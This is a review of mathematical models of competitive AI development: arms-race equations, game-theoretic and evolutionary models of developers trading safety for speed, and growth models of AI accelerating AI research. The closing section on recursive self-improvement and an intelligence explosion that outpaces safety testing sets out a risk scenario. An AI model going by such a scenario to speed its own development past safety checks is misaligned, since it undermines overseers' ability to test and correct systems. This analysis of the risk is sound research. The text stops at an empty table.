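Each side in Richardson's equations responds only to present armaments, or to past ones in the version with delay, and has no goals or expectations. Faria and Martynyuk quote Richardson's view that people are guided by "their traditions, which are fixed, and their instincts, which are mechanical". A developer that behaved this way would ignore a law due to take effect next year, or a rival's plan for a larger model, until x or y had changed. Real companies commit money based on what they expect their rivals to do, and game-theoretic models with foresight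 are meant to capture this.

Richardson's equations have no variable for safety because he was concerned with weapons, where the size of the arsenals was itself the danger. AI risk depends on how capability compares with the safety work behind it. Two developers whose capability has settled at 20 might test their models thoroughly or not at all, and the equations would describe both cases identically. To represent pacing, each developer would need a second variable for safety, and estimates of how much testing it drops when a rival pulls ahead and how far testing slows its progress. The prevention stock in Nagaraj and Lee comes closest to such a variable, but it belongs to a defender facing a separate attacker, whereas an AI developer decides on both the capability and the safety of the same system.

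## Game theory: when rational developers race and when they hold back

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built an early game-theoretic model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), which appeared in a journal in 2016.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, so choosing less safety rarely changes who wins.

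A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, neither knows how capable anyone is, and both choose the same s. Each then wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/2. The gain and the cost are equal at

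s = μ/(2e)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(2e). With μ = 1, it is 50% at the maximum enmity of 1 and zero at an enmity of 0.5. With μ = 0.5, the same two levels of enmity give 75% and 50%.

Safety stays above zero because the gain from winning, se, shrinks as s falls. There is little point in beating a rival to an AI that will probably fail. This balancing loop produces a single level of safety that shifts smoothly with μ and e, so the model has no tipping point. The outcome is still a coordination failure, since each team's expected payoff when μ and e are both 1 is 0.25, but would be 0.5 if both took full precautions. Armstrong and colleagues also find that adding teams usually increases the risk, and that teams are most careful when they know nothing about anyone's capability. In their model, each team chooses only once and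 cannot respond to a rival's actions.

### Racing for a prize of negative value

No team's payoff in that model can fall below zero, so entering the race never hurts. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) drop this limit in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe. When the same total resources are divided among more firms, the firms together spend a larger share on speed.

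They identify a critical market size above which the expected value of reaching AGI changes from positive to negative for a firm, but firms race anyway. According to Dziuda, in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), this is because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

In an invented example, the winner gains 1 if AGI causes no catastrophe, and every firm loses 4 if it does. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the winner can expect 0.9 − 0.4, or 0.5. At 30% the winner can expect 0.7 − 1.2, or −0.5, but a firm that stays out while others race can expect −1.2. Each firm would therefore rather win than stay out, though all of them would be better off if nobody built AGI. The winner's expected payoff turns negative once the chance of catastrophe passes 20%, which is more likely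 in a crowded field because crowding raises the risk.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, applies similar reasoning to the moment of deployment. Two states are each able to deploy AGI worth V. Deployment costs I, the AGI is safe with probability π, and an unsafe one does damage D to both states. The state that deploys first is the leader, and the follower gets a share S of the value if all goes well:

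Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected damage, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a state compares leading with following. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. Leading is better than following when V exceeds I/[(1 − 2S)π], however large D is. But leading has a positive expected payoff only when V exceeds [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π]. Between these two values, in what Tan calls the suicide region, states deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

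With illustrative values of S = 0, π = 0.8, I = 10 and D = 100, a state prefers leading to following once V passes 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only when V is above 37.5. If D doubles to 200, the lower limit stays at 12.5 and the upper one rises to 62.5, so a worse catastrophe widens the suicide region between them without deterring any state.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a first strike avoids the war, so the damage counts only against striking, and a more destructive war makes restraint more attractive. The contrast is sharper if each state believes its own AI is safer than its rival's. Suppose each state puts its own π at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.75. The limit for deployment then falls from 12.5 to 6.25 when D is 100, and to zero when D is 200. The states that fear catastrophe most would deploy soonest, each to stop a rival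 it considers less careful from deploying first.

The cancellation depends on comparing only two outcomes, leading and following. In a third outcome, both states wait and nobody suffers the damage. The table includes this third outcome for V = 20, which is inside the suicide region. In the table, each state has an even chance of being first if both try to deploy.

| Own choice | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
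|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | −20 |
| Deploy | −14 | −17 |

These payoffs make the game a stag hunt. A state does better by waiting if it thinks there is more than about an 18% chance that its rival will wait. When D is 200, this threshold falls to about 8%, so a worse catastrophe makes mutual restraint easier to sustain. Tan's opposite conclusion holds if each state is certain that its rival is about to deploy. He defends that assumption by saying his model describes a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. If V rises to 50, a state that deploys alone can expect to gain 10, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

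Tan also claims that "warning shots", or disasters that don't threaten human existence, will not stop the race because the winner still takes everything. His formula only partly supports this. If a warning shot led states to expect a larger catastrophe, that would change D, which has no effect on the limit for deployment. But it could also convince them that their systems are less safe than they thought. If their estimate of π fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the limit would double from 12.5 to 25, and they would have to wait to deploy AGI until it was worth that much. A warning shot could also change what each state expects the other to do, which Tan holds fixed.

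### A safety threshold that moves

The states in Tan's model make one irreversible decision. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any time, so either can slow down, see how the other responds and speed up again. They wrote the paper after several AI executives called for slower development in September 2026.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. The capability frontier is the higher of the two firms' capabilities. A safety threshold, which stands for the progress of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, that the firms cannot affect. There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at a hazard rate that may grow with the gap between them. The hazard continues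 after a pause until safety catches up, because existing systems stay dangerous. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Until then, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns a profit of

exp(αA − βB)

where α is greater than β and both are positive. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises, and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. If both advance together, each firm's profit grows at α − β. Development itself costs nothing, which is a considerable simplification for an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Firms discount future profits at rate r.

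Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns. In the racing pattern, both firms go at full speed whatever happens. In the pacing pattern, firms that are level with each other race up to the threshold and then move with it at speed g. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until it reaches them. A firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader decides whether and when to let it catch up.

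The simplest case has the same hazard rate, λ, at every point above the threshold. Two firms that start level on the threshold then have these expected payoffs, as multiples of their current yearly profit:

Both pace: 1/[r − g(α − β)]

Both race: 1/[r − (α − β) + λ]

With r = 0.10, α − β = 0.04 and g = 0.5, joint pacing is worth 1/0.08, or 12.5. Joint racing is worth 1/(0.06 + λ), where λ is the annual hazard. That is 14.3 at a hazard of 0.01 and 11.1 at 0.03, so joint racing is worth more than joint pacing only when the hazard is below 0.02 a year.

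This crossing point is the lower of two cutoffs that Fudenberg and Koh derive:

- Only racing is an equilibrium when λ is below (1 − g)(α − β).
- Racing and pacing are both equilibria when λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.
- Only pacing is an equilibrium when λ is above (1 − g)α.

The upper cutoff depends on α itself. If α is 0.08 and β is 0.04, it is 0.04.

| Hazard per year | Both pace | Both race | Equilibria |
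|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.5 | 14.3 | Racing |
| 0.03 | 12.5 | 11.1 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.05 | 12.5 | 9.1 | Pacing |

If the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to an effective hazard, which is the constant hazard rate that would give joint racing the same value.

The cutoffs differ because a firm that slows down alone gives up more than one that slows down together with its rival. If the rival always races, a firm can reduce the risk only while it is ahead, because otherwise the rival's capability sets the frontier. If the leading firm moves along the threshold for a short time before racing again, it avoids the hazard λ for that time but loses capability relative to racing at a rate of 1 − g, and each unit lost lowers its payoff by α. Slowing down alone is therefore worthwhile only when λ exceeds (1 − g)α. If the rival slows down too, each firm gets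 back β for every unit the other gives up, so slowing down is worthwhile once λ exceeds (1 − g)(α − β).

At a hazard of 0.03, both firms would prefer 12.5 to 11.1, but neither can get it by changing course alone. If each expects the other to race, both race, which confirms what each expected. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with different numbers, in which a firm on the threshold has a small lead and its best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. If it expects the rival to pace after catching up, it does best to slow down and wait. If it expects the rival to race regardless, it does best to race at once, which earns it 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3396 for slowing down.

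At a hazard of 0.01, both firms get more from racing than from pacing, so there is no coordination failure between them. Yet disaster is certain eventually, as it is at any constant hazard. The firms accept this because they count only their own lost profits and discount those in the distant future. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that also cared about other people's losses would pace over a wider range.

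Where racing and pacing are both equilibria, two firms can keep each other pacing by threatening to race forever if the other speeds up. That threat does not help at a hazard of 0.01 either, because both firms would be better off if they both raced than if they both paced. Faster progress in safety research lowers both cutoffs. With g at 0.8, they fall to 0.008 and 0.016, so pacing becomes an equilibrium at 0.01. But if the hazard is zero at the threshold and rises in proportion to the distance above it, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as full-speed development.

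The pacing pattern also contains a tipping point in the strict sense. Firms above the threshold have to pause until safety catches up, and they remain exposed to the hazard while they wait. If they are too far above it, the wait is not worthwhile and they keep racing. At a hazard of 0.03, with the other values as before, this happens at a distance of about 1.3, where the wait would take a little over two and a half years. Firms that start on the threshold and race reach that distance in the same time. Firms short of that distance return to the safe path, while firms beyond it move further away, even though both follow the strategy that supports pacing. Lowering the hazard to its earlier level would not by itself return the firms beyond it to the safe path.

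### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

A common argument against any agreement to slow down is that each side gains by defecting, whatever the other does. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that an international treaty on safety seemed "fanciful" because either side could break out of it too easily. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay that quotes him, disputes this view of the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) that has not been peer reviewed, also argues that a moratorium on superintelligence could serve a state's own interests.

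The disagreement comes down to what a state would gain by building superintelligence while its rival refrains. Let winning be worth 1 and a catastrophe be worth −9 to everyone, and let q be the chance that a new system causes one. If neither side builds, both get 0. A state that builds alone has an expected payoff of (1 − q) − 9q, or 1 − 10q. If q is below 10%, this is positive and the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If q is above 10%, a state that trusts its rival to refrain does better by refraining too, and the race is a stag hunt. If a catastrophe were only as bad as winning is good, the threshold would be 50%.

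People who call the race a prisoner's dilemma often stress how bad it is to lose. This affects how much trust is needed, but it does not affect that dividing line. Suppose q is 20% and the harm from losing to a rival whose AI works safely is 1. Each side then does better by refraining if it thinks the chance that the other will refrain is above 44%. If the harm is 5, the chance must be above 71%. Fear of a rival's victory is thus a good reason to doubt that two states will refrain, but it does not show that refraining is against their interests.

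For restraint to be stable, both sides must also believe the risk is high. If one government puts q at 5%, it expects to gain 0.5 by building alone, so it builds. The other government may put q at 20%, but once it expects its rival to build, it does better by building too.

Roussel and colleagues add differences in strength. Two states either pause, which they assume removes the risk, or race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The result depends on the gap in capability, the advantage of winning, uncertainty about what superintelligence would take, and above all the cost of losing control. Four situations can arise:

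- In "safe harmony", the cost of losing control is so high that both states pause whatever the other does.
- In "preemption", racing is the only stable outcome. This situation includes the prisoner's dilemma and is most likely when the states are nearly level.
- In "trust", both would rather pause together than race together, but each fears that the other will race. This is the stag hunt.
- In "subversion", the stronger state pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the weaker one races because it sees a chance to overtake.

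The last case fits neither of the usual games. The weaker state prefers to race even when it knows that the other will pause, so assurance would not solve the problem.

Roussel and colleagues think that the room for a moratorium looks limited but is growing, since open letters, government action and opinion polls suggest that people see the harm from losing control as rising. These are weak measures of the payoffs in the model. A poll of the American public, for example, does not measure how the American and Chinese governments weigh catastrophe against victory.

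Work from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, points in a similar direction. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other. Repeated play, new weapons and the possibility of a preemptive strike make the rivalry worse, but existential risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation. Tan reports that an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game when the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first, but replies that this describes states that have not yet started racing.

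Almost everyone in this dispute therefore accepts that a catastrophe would hurt both sides. They disagree over whether one side can reduce its own risk by holding back. In Tan's model it cannot, because the rival deploys an equally dangerous system anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leading firm can reduce its risk this way for as long as its lead lasts. In the stag hunt, holding back reduces a side's risk if its rival does the same.

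The last disputed assumption is that the winner takes everything. Each model has its own measure of how much better it is to come first than second, such as enmity in Armstrong and colleagues and the follower's share S in Tan. In the example above, raising S from zero to a quarter doubles the value at which states rush to deploy, from 12.5 to 25. When S is a half, the prize is divided equally, so nobody gains by being first and the rush disappears.

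*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* tries to measure how much of the speed of AI development comes from the contest for first place. Its model follows three companies from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human experts in every field. Racing companies get there in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule on how much computing power goes into research would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. Removing the contest for first place would close over 90% of this gap in risk, even if each company still ignored the risk it imposed on the others. The share drops to 69% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, and it is smaller again if the risk imposed on others is removed first.

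These figures are less informative about real companies than they look. The economist Li Gan assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into research, then set the strength of the contest so that they would choose that share. Impatience and the risk borne by others explain less than a tenth of the incentive needed to race at that speed, and the contest accounts for the rest because its strength was chosen to make up the difference. If companies are racing for some other reason, such as overconfidence about safety, the model would attribute that to the contest too.

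### Trust and the choice between equilibria

When racing and pacing are both equilibria, the payoffs do not determine which one will occur. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines how the outcome depends on trust. In its model, two firms advance until they decide to stop, and stopping is permanent. The hazard comes only from development, so it ends when both have stopped. When the risk is high, each firm prefers to stop if and only if the other does.

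If the firms can see each other's decisions immediately and each knows that the other is rational, they stop by a definite point. One firm can stop knowing that its rival will see this and find it best to stop too. If each firm thinks the other may be a type that never stops, the outcome depends on how much they trust each other. With low trust, both race until disaster strikes in every equilibrium. With intermediate trust, they stop immediately in one equilibrium and race to disaster in another. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Delays in noticing that a rival has stopped can also keep the race going.

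The intermediate case has two equilibria, but proving that they exist does not give the probability of either. The middle region of the pacing model leaves the same gap. Roussel and colleagues state that game theory identifies which outcomes are stable, not which strategy a player will adopt. That could depend on history, a public commitment, or what each side believes about the other, none of which are in the equations.

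Two firms racing at full speed could face a hazard rate of 0.01 a year, where both prefer racing, or 0.03, where both regret it, so observing a race does not reveal which situation they are in. Assurance about what the rival will do could end the race at 0.03 but not at 0.01. To tell the two apart, an observer would need to know the hazard rate to within a percentage point or two a year, and no available estimate is that precise. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% risk on surveys of more than 2,700 AI researchers. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of disaster on this scale. These opinions concern total risk over no fixed period, and they vary widely enough to fit any of the three regions.

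The proofs can refute sweeping claims. Under Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions, selfish competitors can hold back, so anyone who says they never can has to explain which assumption fails. Tan's model likewise counters the belief that a sufficiently terrible danger will stop a race by itself. In that model, neither side waits as long as each is sure that the other will deploy, no matter how large the danger grows.

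## Evolutionary models: how unsafe practice spreads through a population of developers

Evolutionary game theory assumes much less foresight than standard game theory, in which firms work out their best strategy in advance. Developers try something, compare results and copy whoever does better. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the approach in 1973 for contests between animals, where a successful behaviour spreads because animals that use it leave more offspring. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) explains that a strategy's success depends on what the rest of the population is doing. The reward for cutting corners can therefore change as the practice spreads.

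Models of the AI race usually describe copying with one formula. From time to time, developer A compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen developer B, and adopts B's strategy with probability

1/(1 + exp(−β(payoff of B − payoff of A)))

The number β measures how strongly payoffs influence copying. Suppose B earns 60 and A earns 50. If β is 0.1, the probability that A copies B is 73%, and the probability that B copies A is 27%. If β is 0.01, the probabilities are about 52% and 48%. If β is zero, payoffs make no difference. Developers also occasionally switch to a random strategy, which allows a practice that has died out to return.

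### A race between safe and unsafe developers

The base model comes from Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*. Developers from a population of 100 meet in pairs and race towards supremacy in some field of AI. Each race works as follows:

- A safe developer needs W rounds to finish. An unsafe one skips precautions, moves s times as fast and needs only W/s.
- In every round the two share a market benefit b in proportion to their speed, and a safe developer pays a cost c for its precautions.
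- The first to finish wins a prize B, or the two split it if they tie.
- A developer that is unsafe throughout suffers a disaster with probability p and loses everything it has earned. One that is unsafe half the time runs half the risk.
- Customers may find out that a developer is unsafe, in which case it loses its benefit for that round.

Some developers are always safe and others always unsafe. A conditional developer begins safely and then repeats its rival's previous move.

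Han and colleagues usually model a short race with B = 10,000, W = 100, b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5. The prize is then worth 100 per round, so b and c are small enough to leave out. Two safe developers tie and earn 50 each per round. An unsafe developer beats a safe one and finishes in two thirds of the time, so it earns 150 per round if it avoids disaster, while its rival gets nothing. Two unsafe developers tie and earn 75 each per round if they avoid disaster. Multiplying the unsafe payoffs by 1 − p gives the averages in the table.

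| Risk of disaster, p | Everyone safe | One unsafe developer among safe ones | Everyone unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 120 | 60 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 60 | 30 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 45 | 22.5 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 15 | 7.5 |

Developers as a group do better when everyone is safe if 50 is more than 75(1 − p), which means that p must exceed 0.33. For any speed, this boundary is

p = 1 − 1/s

Which practice spreads is a separate matter, and Han and colleagues settle it with a test called risk dominance. A strategy is risk-dominant if it earns more than the alternative against a rival who is equally likely to use either. Against such a rival, a safe developer earns the average of 50 and 0, and an unsafe one earns the average of 150 and 75, multiplied by 1 − p. The two are equal when 50 = 225(1 − p), or p = 0.78. The general formula is

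p = 1 − 1/(3s)

In a large population, the risk-dominant of two strategies is the one more likely to take over when a single developer adopts it and all the others use the alternative.

The two boundaries create three regions. When p is below 0.33, unsafe practice spreads, and developers earn more on average than if all were safe. When p is above 0.78, safe practice spreads without regulation. Between these values, unsafe practice spreads even though developers would earn more if all were safe. Han and colleagues call this middle region the dilemma zone.

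At a risk of 0.6, for example, the first unsafe developer earns 60 while the others earn about 50, so some of them copy it. With β at 0.1, there is roughly a two-thirds chance that the whole population eventually becomes unsafe, compared with 1% if copying were random. When half the developers are unsafe, the unsafe ones earn 45 on average and the safe ones earn 25, so the copying continues. Once all the developers are unsafe, each earns 30.

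This outcome is emergent in the strict sense, because no developer ever compared 30 with 50 and chose 30. Each developer compared itself with one other, and the unsafe one of the pair was usually ahead.

### Where the population tips

Whether a lone unsafe developer earns more than its safe rivals also matters for tipping. In the table, it does so only when 150(1 − p) is above 50, or p is below 0.67. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when p is between 0.33 and 0.67, and a stag hunt when p is above 0.67.

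In this stag hunt, the share of developers who must already be safe for safe practice to spread falls as the risk rises. Safe practice needs more than 82% of developers at a risk of 0.7, 50% at 0.78 and 18% at 0.9. Because the threshold crosses 50% at a risk of 0.78, risk dominance switches from unsafe to safe practice there.

Small changes in speed can therefore have lasting effects. The tipping point is at p = 1 − 1/(2s), below which a safe population becomes unstable. Suppose p is 0.7 and skipping precautions makes a developer 1.6 times as fast (s = 1.6). A safe population is then barely stable. If a new technique raises s to 1.7, unsafe developers earn more even when they are rare, and the whole population becomes unsafe. Lowering s to 1.6 again does not reverse this, an effect known as hysteresis, because safe practice would now spread only if about 92% of developers adopted it at once.

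The claim that safety wins above 0.78 applies to the very long run. Han and colleagues calculate the share of time that the population spends in each state over an unlimited period. They assume that random switches are so rare that each new strategy either dies out or takes over before the next switch. At a risk of 0.8, with β at 0.1, a single safe developer has less than one chance in a trillion of converting an unsafe population of 100, so an industry that was already unsafe would stay that way for an extremely long time. If several developers switched at once, they could move the industry past the dividing line much sooner.

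### More rivals and longer races

Han and colleagues also let several developers compete in the same race. With five developers, the lower boundary stays at 0.33 but the upper one rises to 0.94, so the dilemma zone covers most possible risk levels. A larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, who can take the prize from all the safe ones. Because a handful of companies compete at the front of AI, 0.94 is probably a better estimate of the upper boundary than 0.78.

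The length of the race matters even more. If W is a million, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, and developers earn almost everything from the market benefit b. When nobody detects unsafe practice, each developer earns 1 per round if all are safe and 2(1 − p) if all are unsafe, so safety is better for the group when p is above 0.5. But conditional developers become risk-dominant over unsafe ones once p passes 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.5, safe practice tends to spread even though developers would earn more if all were unsafe, which is the reverse of the dilemma in a short race.

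That reversal depends on a questionable assumption. When a conditional developer faces an unsafe rival, only the rival can lose its earnings in a disaster, even though the conditional developer is also unsafe in every round after the first. When Han and colleagues instead assume that both developers lose everything in a disaster, the boundary for conditional developers also rises to 0.5 and the gap disappears. The conclusion that some long races need more risk-taking is therefore much weaker than the result for short races.

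### Unequal developers on a network

In the base model, every developer is equally likely to meet every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead places developers on networks, where each one races against and copies only its neighbours. It compares a fully mixed population of 100 developers with a square grid of 1,024, each with four neighbours, and with two kinds of scale-free network, each with 1,000 developers and an average of four links per developer. In a scale-free network, a few hubs have very many links and most developers have only a few. In one of the two kinds, a developer's neighbours are often linked to each other too.

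Placing developers on a grid changed almost nothing. Safe practice became slightly more common near the upper boundary, and giving each developer eight neighbours made no real difference. On the scale-free networks, unsafe practice was less common at nearly every combination of speed and risk in short races, especially where a developer's neighbours were also linked to each other. The improvement was greatest towards the top of the dilemma zone, at risks of about 0.65 to 0.78, and disappeared towards the bottom. In long races, the same networks sometimes made unsafe practice more common even where safety was better for the group.

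This happens because neighbours copy a successful hub, and their choices then affect what the hub earns. With a risk of 0.5, a hub with 40 links earns 50 from each race, or 2,000 in total, if it and its neighbours are all safe. That is far more than a developer with two links can earn by any means, so the hub's neighbours copy it. An unsafe hub earns 3,000 while its neighbours are safe, but its payoff falls to 1,500 once they copy it, which is less than a safe hub earns among safe neighbours.

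Cimpeanu and colleagues also made some developers permanently safe, whatever their neighbours earned. In short races within the dilemma zone, converting the best-connected hubs sharply reduced unsafe practice among other developers, but converting more developers soon added little. In long races, converting only the largest hub, 0.1% of the population, was usually enough to make everyone safe, even when risk-taking would have earned the group more. But in a fully mixed population, converting 10% of developers had very little effect on the rest.

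All this depends on hubs earning more because they have many links. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of links, the results were close to those for the grid. With that change, the safe hub in the example above earns 50, while an unsafe neighbour that races only against safe rivals earns 75 and is the one to copy.

Adding up payoffs across links makes sense if each link is a separate market with its own prize, and Cimpeanu and colleagues point out that some companies compete in many markets and others in few. It makes less sense for a contest over one prize, such as being first to build AGI. The companies in that contest all compete with one another, which resembles the fully mixed population more than a network with hubs. Cimpeanu and colleagues acknowledge that the real network's structure is uncertain, and recommend investigating it before deciding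 on regulation.

### Whose disaster?

In the base model, a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk, whereas a global catastrophe would hurt others too. Han and colleagues therefore model a version in which the safe rival also loses some or all of its payoff. In short races this does not move the boundaries, because a safe developer that has lost to an unsafe one has almost no payoff left to lose.

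Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, defend the original assumption more directly. They contrast AI with climate change, where everyone shares the risk, and with nuclear weapons, which seldom endanger their owners by accident. They argue that many of the most severe risks of advanced AI may fall first and most directly on its developers and immediate users. That is plausible for a faulty product or a system that damages the company running it. But a catastrophe that spreads from one company to everyone leaves careful developers no better off than careless ones, and in the model safe practice spreads only if careful developers do better.

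Suppose instead that a disaster wipes out every developer's payoff, including those of developers in other races. The factor 1 − p then applies to safe and unsafe developers alike. If a share x of developers are safe, a safe one earns 50x(1 − p) and an unsafe one earns 75(1 + x)(1 − p). Unless disaster is certain, the unsafe one earns more whatever the value of x, so unsafe practice spreads. Tan's cancellation effect has the same cause, but here it arises without developers reasoning strategically.

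Developers also need to observe outcomes before they can copy what succeeds. The model's payoffs are averages over many races, including those that ended in disaster. At a risk of 0.6, developers would see six in ten unsafe races fail and could learn from them. They cannot learn this way from a catastrophe that happens only once, because until it happens the only unsafe developers to observe are successful ones, who earn between 75 and 150 per round while safe ones earn at most 50. The three regions therefore apply much better to product recalls, lawsuits and failed launches than to extinction.

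Social welfare in the model is the average payoff of the developers and excludes the public, which is how a 30% chance of disaster can be better for the group than safety. If a disaster also did harm to everyone else equal to nine times what an unsafe developer earns when all goes well, safety would be better overall whenever the chance of disaster exceeded about 3%, rather than 33%. Developers would still copy unsafe rivals exactly as before, so most of the region in which unsafe practice looks harmless would become part of the dilemma.

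### Users, language models and missing data

Han, Leibo and colleagues concede that existing models concentrate on winner-takes-all races, although open and commercial AI models already coexist. They add that the models leave out users, whose trust affects how fast the technology spreads. Some recent work includes them, such as *Trust or Check?* (2026), in which users decide whether to adopt an AI system and whether to monitor its creator. In its model, creators have a robust incentive to be safe only when monitoring is affordable and the penalties for unsafe behaviour are meaningful. The paper also uses risk dominance, but because that test compares only two strategies at a time, it adds simulations in which all the strategies change together.

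*Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) models users, developers, regulators and media commentators as four populations that influence one another. It builds on an earlier result that development became safe only if users based their trust in developers on how effective the regulators were. It also compares the evolutionary predictions with the choices of language models playing the same roles. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) makes the same comparison for a version without commentators. Later versions of the race model by Han and his co-authors add sanctions, rewards and voluntary commitments.

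*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares an evolutionary model's predictions with a language model's choices in the same game. A player who is always unsafe and wins or ties has a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the risk level. With strong selection, the evolutionary model predicts unsafe choices 99.2%, 98.0% and 1.9% of the time at these levels, so nearly the whole population switches from unsafe to safe choices as the risk rises from 60% to 90%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, made no unsafe choices at any level when the prompt described a technology race. When the prompt told other stories with the same rules, the model made unsafe choices between zero and about 33% of the time.

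Pham and colleagues do not count this as a failed prediction, because the evolutionary model describes a population that learns by copying, while the language model was answering prompts. The language model also followed the game poorly, working out the next state correctly in only 22% of test questions. Results from human players are a more serious problem for the predicted sudden change between regions. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players were about equally unsafe at 60% and 90%, and the evolutionary model fitted their behaviour best with β at only 0.01 and frequent random switching. Copying that noisy mostly removes the sudden change.

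Large AI companies may not copy each other in this way, because a company's leaders can negotiate with a rival or refuse to follow it. Chance also has much more influence in a group of five than in a population of 100. The small number of companies has less effect on the boundaries. With five developers that still meet in pairs, the upper boundary rises from 0.78 to about 0.85.

The formulas also need values for p and s, and nobody has estimated either from data. Han and colleagues give the lack of data as their reason for building a model. They also list effects they left out, such as a loss of public trust that could lengthen the race, or the possibility that AGI requires winning several races. In *Evolutionary game theory*, Han (2023) accepts that proper regulation requires estimates of both the risk and the gain from taking it, and that the data usually do not exist early in a technology's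 development.

At a risk of 0.3, safety is better for developers as a group if skipping precautions makes them 1.4 times as fast, but not if it makes them 1.5 times as fast. An all-safe population earns 50 per round in both cases, while an all-unsafe one earns 49 in the first and 52.5 in the second. A regulator who followed the model would restrain unsafe developers at 1.4 but not at 1.5, so rough estimates may not be enough.

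## Growth models: AI that speeds up AI research

In growth models, a developer's pace depends on how capable its AI has become, whereas in the game-theoretic and evolutionary models, a developer at full speed always advances at the same pace. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them. The systems also run experiments and help to choose between research ideas. A better system does more of this work, so the next system arrives sooner. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965 and predicted an "intelligence explosion". Many researchers now call the loop recursive self-improvement.

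A faster loop turns the same lead in time into a larger lead in capability. If capability doubles once a year, a leader three months ahead of its rival is 19% more capable. If automated research raises the pace to one doubling a month, that leader is eight times as capable as its rival. For this reason Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, thinks the loop makes a winner-takes-all contest more likely. Chan and colleagues add that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, which gives its rivals a reason to attack before that happens.

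The loop also shortens the time for safety work. At the slow pace, the newest system is 12% more capable than the tested one by the end of a two-month test programme. At the fast pace, it is four times as capable. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, with the values used earlier, two firms do better by pacing together once the yearly hazard exceeds 0.02. If full speed rises tenfold while safety research continues as before, that threshold rises to 0.38, because each firm gives up far more growth by holding back. AI could speed up safety research too, but not equally in every area. Chan and colleagues point out that a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person.

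### The growth equation

Most models of the loop start from one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A measures how good the AI is, k sets the pace, and r determines how strongly A feeds back into its own growth. When r is 1, growth is exponential. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and A goes to infinity in a finite time, which is called a finite-time singularity. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. The table shows A when k is 1 per year and A starts at 1.

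| r | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 4 years | After 4.5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
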